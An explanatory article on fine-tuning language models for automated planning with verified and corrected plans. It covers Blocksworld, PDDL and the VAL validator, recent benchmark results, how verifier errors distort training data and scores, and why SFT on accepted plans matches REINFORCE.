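# Fine-tuning language models on verified and corrected plans

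## Plans, plan checking and fine-tuning

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds a sequence of actions leading from a given starting situation to a goal. Since the 1970s, its main tools have been search programs. Large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, can also write plans when a user describes the problem in ordinary words or a formal notation. Such a plan may read well and still fail because one of its steps is impossible, it stops short of the goal, or it breaks a safety rule. Fine-tuning on verified and corrected plans is one remedy. Developers collect plans that a checking program or another judge has accepted, including repaired versions of plans that first failed, and train the model further on them. They aim to make the model plan better from the task description alone.

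### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld, the field's usual teaching example, has a table, some blocks and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to put A on B.

A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "C is on A". An *action* changes the state. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the hand can carry it out, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to turn the starting state into one where the goal holds. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a paper on training models to recover from mistakes, lists the four Blocksworld actions as pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Picking up takes a block from the table, while unstacking takes a block off another block. Both need an empty hand and a "clear"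 block, meaning one with nothing on top of it. Stacking needs a clear block to receive the one in the hand.

Four steps solve the problem:

| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1. Unstack C from A | C on A; C clear; hand empty | A and B on the table; A and B clear; hand holds C |
| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table; all clear; hand empty |
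| 3. Pick up A | A on the table; A clear; hand empty | B and C on the table; B and C clear; hand holds A |
| 4. Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B clear | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, write the update as a rule on sets. An action a has a set pre(a) of preconditions, a set add(a) of facts that become true and a set del(a) of facts that become false. Carrying it out in state s gives

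s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. In step 3, del(a) holds "A is on the table", "A is clear" and "the hand is empty", and add(a) holds "the hand holds A". Facts in neither set carry over, so B is still on the table afterwards.

A plan is *executable* if each action's preconditions hold when the action is performed. It is *valid* if it also reaches the goal and obeys every constraint in the problem. Steps 1 and 2 on their own are executable but not valid. The hand can perform both, but A is still on the table at the end. The plan "pick up A, stack A on B" contains the two actions most obviously needed for the goal, but the first one fails because C is on top of A. If C may never touch the table, the four-step plan is invalid, and so is every other plan. C would have to stay in the hand, on A or on B, and each of those positions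 prevents the hand from stacking A on B. Some papers call a plan valid when it is only executable.

### PDDL and VAL

A checking program needs the problem in a notation with an exact meaning. The standard one is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits the description in two. The domain file holds the action rules, which are the same for every Blocksworld problem. The problem file holds the objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is the rule for picking up a block, followed by the core of the three-block problem:

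```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (handempty))))

(:objects A B C)
(:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
       (clear C) (clear B) (handempty))
(:goal (on A B))
```

The variable `?x` lets one rule cover every block. PDDL3, a later version of the language, adds constraints on the whole course of a plan, such as the order in which things must happen.

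People seldom describe a task completely. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, described planning domains at three levels of naturalness. They point out that a very natural description of picking up a block would leave out that the hand is then no longer empty. A model that plans from ordinary language has to supply such facts itself.

VAL is the standard program for checking PDDL plans. It simulates the actions in order from the starting state and reports whether the plan succeeds and, if not, where it fails. A problem can have many valid plans. With the three blocks, for example, the hand could also put C down, stack B on C and then stack A on B, which takes six actions instead of four but is just as valid. Huang and Zhang use VAL because it can check any such plan without a model answer to compare it with.

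The *valid plan rate* is the share of test problems for which the model's plan is valid. The share of executable plans can be much higher. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 40 solvable tasks from five domains. The models received the tasks in plain language, and VAL checked their answers against a hidden PDDL version. When Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered directly, 45% of its plans were executable and only 25% were valid. When OpenAI's larger GPT-4o did some reasoning before answering, 80% were executable and 77.5% were valid. A high executable rate is therefore weak evidence of planning in a small model, though it is close to the valid plan rate in a stronger one.

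### How well prompted models plan

A solved problem included in a prompt is called an *in-context example*, and a prompt without any is *zero-shot*. Several studies from 2022 to 2024 reached the now outdated conclusion that language models could not reliably solve even small Blocksworld problems zero-shot. Huang and Zhang still found this with GPT-4o, which solved 33 of 100 Blocksworld problems, and none when nonsense words replaced the names of blocks and actions.

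In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) track how planning performance changed across model generations, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro of 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. In a second version of the tasks, random strings replaced all names. They compared the models with symbolic planners, which search for a plan from the PDDL description. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

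| Planner | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where a worker collects tools and tightens nuts, but only 16 in Rovers, where planetary vehicles gather samples and send data. LAMA, an older symbolic planner, solved 34 of the Rovers tasks. The test was not strictly zero-shot, because the prompt included two solved problems and a checklist of common mistakes. The solved problems came from other domains, so the model still had to get the tested domain's action rules from the PDDL file.

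The right-hand column is relevant to an old suspicion that models recall familiar puzzles instead of working them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks without the names. Its reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. It solved only seven fewer tasks in the four domains it never recognised. Weaker models rely on names much more. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed only the predicates of Blocksworld, the words for facts such as "on" and "clear", and left the rules and the shortest plans unchanged. Their test model's valid plan rate fell from 67.5% to 40%.

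Problem size limits language models' planning less than it used to. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro one solved Blocksworld problem, then a series of harder ones with between 4 and 220 blocks to rearrange into a new tower. About 58% of its plans were valid, including some for problems with more than 100 blocks to rearrange, while LAMA, a classical planner, began to have difficulty at around 25.

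How much of this depends on reasoning before the answer? Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's jump over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training on problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways too. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, strictly zero-shot and with the same model on both sides, though only on older models without built-in reasoning. They asked for the plan directly, and then again after an instruction to think step by step:

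| Model | Valid plans, direct answer | Valid plans, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% |

With 40 tasks per model, none of these differences remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the gains are likely but not certain. Across all the prompting methods, 89% of the failed plans failed because an action's preconditions did not hold. Ten further tasks had no solution, and the models identified them as unsolvable in only 22 of 240 attempts.

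Newer models often have a reasoning mode that the user can switch off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that in the open Qwen3 family, both modes share the same weights. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models from three families with reasoning on and off, using 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Reasoning and larger size both helped with local questions, such as whether an action can apply now and what the state will be afterwards, but helped little with global ones, such as whether any sequence of actions could ever reach a given state. In the statistical model that fits the answers best, the chance of success is the product of two abilities, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. The prompts included a few examples, and the questions did not ask for whole plans.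 None of these studies includes a more conclusive test, in which a 2026 frontier model writes whole plans zero-shot with its reasoning on and then off.

Scores also depend on how plans are marked. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four sets of problems from PlanBench, a widely used planning benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash on its own scored between 97% and 99%, and GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49%. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, marked each plan by comparing it with a reference plan. This method may reject a valid plan that differs from the reference, like the six-step plan for the three blocks. Marking GPT-5.4's answers repeatedly also changed its scores by 6 to 10 points. The gap between the two models is probably real, but the measurement of its size is unreliable.

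Outside PDDL, language models still fail many puzzles in recent tests. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74% of Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and a risk of getting stuck, and 19% of those with four boxes. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 44% to 17%. In *MindTopo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged about 50% on planning puzzles about shapes and connections. It scored 82% on the easy ones, compared with almost 100% for people.

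The blanket claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. Still, the best results come from very large models that reason at length, which takes a lot of computing resources. Corrêa and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, while a symbolic planner typically solves a task within seconds on one processor core. A small model that answers immediately, such as GPT-4o-mini, which scored 12.5%, has much more to gain from further training.

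### Two ways to teach a domain

A developer can teach a model a domain by putting solved problems in the prompt or by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The first method needs no training. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested models from late 2024 with between 0 and 64 examples in the prompt. They also kept failed plans and the model's own criticism of them in the prompt. This material affects the model only while it is in the prompt, so the model must process the same examples again for every new problem.

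Putting solved examples in the prompt is not always possible. There may be no solved problems from the domain. Each example includes a starting state, a goal and a plan, so the examples may not fit in the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The self-critique procedure just described stops when the prompt passes a length limit. The model may also be a small one that runs on a robot, where memory is scarce and a long prompt delays every answer. Small models may also benefit less from the prompt's contents. The self-critique method helped Gemma-2 27B, an open model, only modestly on a package-delivery domain and not at all on Blocksworld.

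Fine-tuning requires solved problems at training time instead of at run time, so a zero-shot prompt is enough afterwards. Verma and colleagues point out that fine-tuning adds the cost of training and that the model tends to specialise in the domains and problem types it trained on.

### SFT, LoRA and GRPO

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given outputs. Each training example pairs a prompt xᵢ, here a planning problem, with a target yᵢ, here an accepted plan. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss

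L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

where N is the number of examples and p is the probability that the model gives to the target plan after reading the prompt. In words, the loss is minus the average log probability of the target plan given the prompt. A target with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the log probability of a plan is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

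This formula does not test preconditions. If the target for the three blocks is the four-step plan, the valid six-step plan and the impossible "pick up A, stack A on B" both count only as text that differs from the target. Anything SFT teaches about validity must come from the choice of targets, which a verifier makes.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each chosen matrix W the product BA of two thin matrices, and training changes only B and A. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns and thin matrices 16 wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA limits the change to the weights and stores it compactly, and it works with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

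Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own outputs and needs no target text. For each prompt the model writes a group of plans, a verifier or another scoring rule gives each plan i a reward rᵢ, and training makes a plan more or less likely according to its advantage, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, define as

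Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

with ε a small number that prevents division by zero. If VAL accepts one plan out of four, that plan becomes more likely and the other three less so, but if it rejects all four and each gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives the model no reason to prefer one plan to another.

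## What a verifier checks and the errors it can make

A verifier selects the plans a model trains on and scores the plans the model writes afterwards. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method for training small planning models for robots, uses the same verifier to filter training data, compute rewards and measure success. This is convenient, but any mistake in the verifier then affects both the training data and the test score, and the results will not show it. A verifier therefore needs to be checked as carefully as any other measuring instrument.

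### The order of the checks

Xu and colleagues' verifier runs four checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fails:

1. Format: the program can parse the output, and every action and object in it exists in the problem.
2. Preconditions: each action is possible when its turn comes.
3. Constraints: the sequence of states obeys every safety rule supplied.
4. Goal: the final state satisfies the goal.

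Each output therefore falls into exactly one of five categories. The earlier three-block problem can illustrate all five if we add a rule that A may go on B only after B has been on C, which is written in PDDL3 as `(sometime-before (on A B) (on B C))`.

| Model's output | Category |
|---|---|
| "Move C out of the way and put A on B" | Format error: no such actions |
| Pick up A, stack A on B | Precondition violation: C is on A |
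| Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | Safety violation: B was never on C |
| Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C | Goal failure: A is still on the table |
| The same four steps, then pick up A, stack A on B | Success |

Other studies categorize failures slightly differently. Debnath and colleagues had no constraints to check, and they counted refusals to give a plan separately from invalid plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had a category for models that declared a solvable problem unsolvable. A reader has to check what each category includes before comparing failure rates from two papers.

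### How early failures hide later ones

A plan that fails the precondition check never gets a safety check. The count of safety violations therefore covers only the plans that got that far, and a poor planner can have a spotless safety record. Xu and colleagues' results on 200 test problems with safety constraints show how large this effect can be (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Success | Goal failure | Safety violation | Precondition violation | Format error |
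|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
| Llama-8B before fine-tuning | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 55.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 59.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 36.5 | 2.5 |

The two small models that solved nothing had 95% or more of their plans fail before the safety check, so they look safer than GPT-5.6 Sol if judged by the safety column alone.

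Xu and colleagues correct for this with a conditional rate, the share of executable, goal-reaching plans that break a constraint. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on plans for problems without constraints and tested it on problems with them. Of its 200 plans, 35 reached the goal, and 28 of those broke a constraint. Those 28 are 14% of all its plans but 80% of the ones that reached the goal. Another version, trained on plans that had to change to obey a constraint, produced 119 plans that reached the goal, of which one (0.8%) broke a constraint. The 80% is imprecise because it rests on only 35 plans (the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 90%), but the difference between the two versions is far too large to be chance. The conditional rate still leaves out plans that break a constraint and also miss the goal.

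Training can seem to make a model less safe. In *SafeGen-LLM*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed the open model Mistral-7B on 50 Blocksworld problems. Safety violations rose from 2% before training to 10% after SFT, then fell to 4% after GRPO, while precondition violations fell from 98% to 20% to 8%. Before training, only one plan passed the precondition check, and it broke a safety rule. Among plans that passed the check, about 13% broke a safety rule after SFT and under 5% after GRPO. Fan and colleagues warn that the low starting figure does not reflect real safety awareness. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they also treat a safety violation as worse than a precondition violation, so the raw safety percentages in the two papers are not directly comparable.

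Precondition failures can hide goal failures in the same way. *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation* (Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues, 2025) added a validator to PlanGPT, a small model trained from scratch on planning problems. The validator discards any partial plan as soon as one of its actions is impossible, which reduced precondition violations to zero. In Logistics, a package-delivery domain, the share of problems solved rose from 63.7% to 79.5%, but the number of plans that missed the goal also rose, from 1,126 to 1,360. In Depots, that number rose from 75 to 189, probably because, as in Logistics, some plans that would have failed on a precondition now ran to the end and missed the goal. In a third domain, Driverlog, goal failures fell.

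VAL's web page, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists an option that continues the simulation after a failed precondition, although VAL still rejects the plan. A researcher can use this option to look for further faults, but everything after the first failure is hypothetical because the plan could not have got that far.

### Kinds of verifier

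| Verifier | What it needs | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VAL or a similar simulator | Complete PDDL files | Anything the PDDL leaves out |
| Temporal logic model checker | A formal model of the task and a formula for each rule | Anything lost in translation into logic |
| Trained classifier | Examples of legal and illegal actions | Some illegal actions pass and some legal ones do not |
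| Language model as judge | A task description and a prompt | Many bad plans pass, and verdicts vary between runs |
| Person | Time and knowledge of the task | Slips in long plans |

VAL is the most reliable of these for ordinary PDDL problems, though it has bugs. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports cases where VAL accepted incorrect plans and others where it crashed on correct ones. The paper points to VAL's heavily optimised C++ code, which makes it hard to see whether the program matches the meaning of PDDL. It presents a validator with a proof of correctness checked by the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. This validator defines a valid plan in 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL.

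*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended this work to plans whose actions have start times and durations. VAL treats actions as simultaneous if they are closer together in time than a tolerance the user sets, so it can reject a valid timed plan if that tolerance is too high. VAL and the proven validator agreed on every plan tested for problems from the 2014 International Planning Competition, so VAL's bugs seem to matter little on standard benchmarks. But PDDL3 constraints are not among the listed features of either proven validator, so a safety study like Fan and colleagues' still has to rely on VAL's unproven code.

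Validity is sometimes too low a standard, so developers add other checks. *ProtoReasoning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on several kinds of PDDL tasks. For tasks that required the lowest-cost plan, VAL had to accept the answer, and the plan's cost had to match the best cost found by a symbolic planner. For tasks that required filling gaps in a partial plan, the given actions also had to stay in their exact positions.

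A model checker tests a formal model against rules written in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with operators for time. In linear temporal logic, G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". The rule that C never touches the table becomes G ¬ontable(C). The rule in the five-category example becomes ¬on(A,B) U on(B,C), which says that A stays off B until B has been on C. A model checker can also examine every possible run of a system, whereas VAL simulates one plan at a time. But Abdulaziz and Koller point out that the user has to trust both the program that translates the problem into logic and the model checker.

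A trained classifier can help when nobody has written down the action rules. Arora and Kambhampati (2023) built an early classifier of this kind in *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write Blocksworld plans one action at a time, along with the state after each action. They then trained a copy of that model to judge whether an action is legal in a given state. The legal examples came from sequences of random legal moves. For illegal examples, they paired each state with an action picked at random from the dataset, which would rarely be legal in that state.

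At test time, the classifier judged each action, and the planner started over whenever an action was rejected, for up to 25 attempts. On 200 new problems, the share solved rose from 37.5% to 65.5%, and the share with an illegal action in the proposed plan fell from 52.5% to 5%.

That was a large gain, but at least one in twenty of the plans the classifier accepted was still illegal. The design suggests two reasons. Random actions are mostly obvious mistakes, so the classifier was trained on few of the near misses that a trained planner tends to produce. It also checked each action against the state the planner had written down, which could itself be wrong. Arora and Kambhampati acknowledge that their classifier can both accept illegal actions and reject legal ones.

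Language models need even less preparation, since a prompt can turn one into a judge. Bohnet and colleagues, in their study of self-critique, cite work from 2023 in which language models missed nearly all the invalid plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also describe language-model judges as lenient and sensitive to how a question is framed. Bohnet and colleagues got much better results by giving the judge the action rules and telling it to check the preconditions and work out the next state at each step of the plan. This kind of self-critique raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, from 49.8% to 89.3% on problems with three to five blocks, as measured by VAL. When the judge took a majority vote over five verdicts, the results came close to those with VAL as the judge.

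Those scores are for finished plans, so they do not measure the judge's own error rate. Voting removes only errors that vary between attempts. If a model consistently misapplies a rule, it is likely to misjudge the same plans all five times.

People can also check plans, but Abdulaziz and Lammich call this infeasible for long plans in large problems, and Arora and Kambhampati call human labelling of bad examples cumbersome and expensive. People are more useful for checking a small number of rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn their PDDL files into plain descriptions, then checked the descriptions against the files by hand.

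### Verdicts and diagnoses

A yes-or-no verdict is enough to filter plans and calculate a success rate, but correcting a failed plan takes more information. VAL can identify both the step that fails and the facts that would have to change. For the plan "pick up A, stack A on B", the useful message is that the first action fails because A is not clear.

Even this message gives only the missing fact and not the actions that would make it true, which here are "unstack C from A" and "put down C". In longer plans, the mistake may come many steps before the failure, for instance when the hand buries a block that it will need later. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) therefore adds a second test for models that write out their working. The test simulates the plan step by step to find the first error in the model's working, which can come before any action fails.

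Detailed output also allows graded rewards, in which a plan that fails late or less seriously scores higher than one that fails at once.

### How verifier errors get into the training data

Suppose that a share p of a model's candidate plans is valid. The verifier accepts valid plans at rate s and invalid ones at rate f. Out of all candidates, a share ps is valid and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is invalid and accepted. The share of accepted plans that are really valid is therefore

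ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Take a verifier that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of plan, so that s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, and a weak model with p = 0.1. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are valid and 95 of those get through. The other 900 are invalid and 45 of those get through as well. The training set then has 140 plans, and almost a third of them are wrong. With the same verifier and a better model, at p = 0.6, about 97% of the accepted plans are valid. The table shows the share of valid plans in the training set for three false-acceptance rates, with s fixed at 0.95:

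| Valid candidates (p) | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66% | 28% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 68% | 35% |
| 30% | 98% | 89% | 67% |
| 60% | 99% | 97% | 88% |

When an imperfect judge filters a model's own plans, the weakest models end up with the highest share of wrong plans in their training data. The small models in Xu and colleagues' test solved none of the 200 problems before fine-tuning, so any of their plans that such a judge accepted would have been wrong. One way to avoid this is to start with better candidate plans. Xu and colleagues took most of their training plans from symbolic planners and some from a stronger language model, and kept only those that passed the verifier.

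The formula also shows why wrong acceptances are the first errors to reduce. The odds that an accepted plan is valid are (s/f) × p/(1 − p). Raising s from 0.95 to 1 improves these odds by about 5%, while cutting f from 0.05 to 0.005 makes them ten times better. For 95% of accepted plans to be valid at p = 0.1, a verifier with s = 0.95 would need f below about 0.006. Rejecting some valid plans is therefore worthwhile if it keeps wrong acceptances very low, provided that generating candidates takes little compute.

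Wrong rejections still do some harm, because they can skew the training set toward short plans. If a classifier checks each action separately and wrongly rejects 2% of legal ones, a valid plan with n actions passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, assuming the errors are independent. That is 92% for four actions and 67% for twenty. The classifier would then remove many valid long plans, which are often the ones a model most needs to learn from.

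The same errors affect the test score. If the verifier that selected the data also scores the final plans, a model with a true success rate of p has a measured rate of ps + (1 − p)f. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a true rate of 10% is measured as 14%, and a true rate of 60% as 59%. Anyone who knows s and f can recover the true rate using p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f). A sample of plans checked with VAL would be enough to estimate both s and f.

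This arithmetic assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject every valid plan and equally likely to accept every invalid one. Real verifiers tend to miss particular kinds of error. If a judge never detects that a hand is already full, the wrong plans it accepts will share that fault, and training on them will teach it to the model. The model then writes more such plans, which raises f and the measured success rate even if the model has become worse. A second verifier of a different kind can reveal this problem.

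### Errors in the specification

Every formula above depends on the assumption that "valid" means what the developer wants. A verifier can only check a plan against its rules, which may be wrong. Suppose the Blocksworld file omits the rule that the hand is no longer empty after unstacking a block. The plan "unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B" then passes every check, although the hand holds two blocks at once. VAL would have no bug, and under the file's rules s would be 1 and f would be 0. A symbolic planner searching for the shortest plan would even choose this three-step plan over the correct four-step one, and could fill the training set with similar plans.

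Such errors are common when language models write the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning, though current models may do better. The review also notes that many mistranslations are still correct in form, so a syntax check will not catch them.

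Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, give an example without intending to. Their system uses a language model to turn a household task into temporal logic and then asks a language model to check the plan with the formula as a guide. For "Heat water, add tea, serve", the formula is

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve).

This formula requires each step to happen at some point, but in any order. A robot that serves an empty cup, then adds the tea and finally heats the water would satisfy it. To enforce the order, the formula would also need (¬add_tea U heat_water) and (¬serve U add_tea). Grigorev and colleagues check their formulas with a software library, but only for syntax, so this formula would pass. Their language model may still detect a bad order from common sense, but a strict model checker using the same formula would accept it.

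Rules can also be correct but incomplete. Xu and colleagues say that their constraints do not capture every real-world hazard. When they ran Blocksworld plans on a desktop robot arm, the verifier accepted 36 plans from two versions of their model, and the arm failed to complete nine of them. Sometimes it placed a block too inaccurately for the stack to stand, and sometimes the stack went beyond the arm's reach. A developer could add a height limit to the PDDL file, but inaccurate placement is much harder to write as a precondition.

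## Theory of training on accepted plans

SFT makes a model more likely to write text like its training targets. If a verifier lets only valid plans into the training set, the valid plan rate should rise. This argument is exact for a single training step on plans the model has just written, but only approximate for real training runs, which take hundreds of steps, often on older plans. The reasoning below assumes the verifier makes no errors.

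### The filtered distribution

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes plan y for problem x, and let R(x, y) be 1 if the plan is valid and 0 if it is not. The chance that the model solves the problem in one attempt is the total probability of its valid plans:

p(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y).

A developer who samples many plans and throws away the invalid ones is sampling from

π⁺(y | x) = π(y | x) R(x, y) / p(x).

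This is the model's own distribution restricted to valid plans and renormalised, which means divided by p(x) so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Take the three-block problem, where C is on A and the goal is A on B, and an invented model that solves it 40% of the time:

| Plan | Probability before the filter | Probability after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The four-step plan | 0.30 | 0.75 |
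| The six-step plan | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Pick up A, stack A on B (impossible) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Other invalid plans | 0.20 | 0 |

The filter adds no new plans, and the four-step plan is still three times as likely as the six-step one.

Suppose SFT now changes the model from π to π′. On valid plans π equals p times π⁺, so the new chance of success is

p′ = p × (average of π′/π over plans drawn from π⁺).

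The average of a set of ratios is never smaller than the exponential of their average logarithm. If SFT lowers the average loss on plans from π⁺ by Δ, it follows that

p′ ≥ p × e^Δ.

A drop of 0.3 in the loss would therefore raise the hypothetical model's success rate from 40% to at least 54%. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) similarly describes SFT on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when only success earns a reward.

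The guarantee concerns the average loss over all of π⁺, and a model that memorises a few accepted plans can lower its training loss without lowering that average. With many problems, a lower average loss guarantees only a higher average of log p, so the model may get worse at some of them. The guarantee also covers only the problems in the training set, so experiments are needed to find out whether the trained model writes better plans for new ones.

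### Why SFT on accepted plans matches REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The model writes an output and receives a reward, and training makes that output more likely in proportion to the reward. Training aims to maximise the average reward, J. If a valid plan earns 1 and an invalid one 0, J is the fraction of the model's plans on the training problems that are valid.

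Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that SFT on a model's own valid outputs moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE with this reward. In the derivation, ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest.

1. For one problem, J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y). The reward does not depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y | x).
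2. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs: ∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].
3. With N sampled plans, the estimate of ∇J is (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ).
4. Invalid plans have Rᵢ = 0 and drop out. If N⁺ plans are valid, the estimate becomes (1/N) Σ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over those plans only.
5. The SFT loss on the same plans is L = −(1/N⁺) Σ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), so ∇L = −(1/N⁺) Σ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ).
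6. Comparing steps 4 and 5 gives: estimate of ∇J = −(N⁺/N) ∇L.

REINFORCE moves the weights along ∇J and SFT moves them against ∇L, so both move them in the same direction, and only the step length differs. If 100 of 1,000 plans are valid, the REINFORCE step is a tenth as long as the SFT step, which a higher learning rate can offset. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, derives the same result for answers to maths problems.

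Neither method directly lowers the probability of an invalid plan, which falls only because valid plans become more likely. GRPO does directly lower the probability of outputs that score below the group's average, but on a single problem this does not change the average direction of the update. Kim and Barke (2026) show in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* that, ignoring clipping and similar refinements, GRPO's expected update on one problem is a positive multiple of the REINFORCE gradient. The methods differ in how noisy their updates are and in how much weight they give each problem.

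The reward also applies to any reasoning the model writes before its plan. If the model reaches a valid plan through a false step, SFT reinforces that step too.

### Where practice departs from the result

Step 3 of the derivation requires plans sampled from the model with its current weights. The first update changes the weights, so the remaining plans come from an older model. Corrêa and colleagues trained their last Blocksworld model on 356 outputs, minus a tenth held back for validation, in two passes with one output per update. That is about 640 updates, of which at most the first could meet the requirement. They also restarted from the original model in every round, so outputs sampled from later models did not come from the model being trained, even at the first update.

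Small updates keep the model close to the one that generated the plans, so the result may remain a good approximation for a while. Over many epochs on fixed data, the two methods have different objectives. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that SFT on successful outputs trains a model to mimic the filtered distribution of the source that produced them. For the invented model, that distribution has three four-step plans for every six-step one. REINFORCE with fresh samples has no such target, since any mixture of valid plans earns the full reward.

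Corrêa and colleagues deal with older data in their second proposition. Let a share λ of the accepted plans come from an earlier model or another source, π_β, and the rest from the current model. SFT on the mixture then acts like REINFORCE on valid plans with an effective reward proportional to

(1 − λ) + λ π_β(y | x) / π(y | x).

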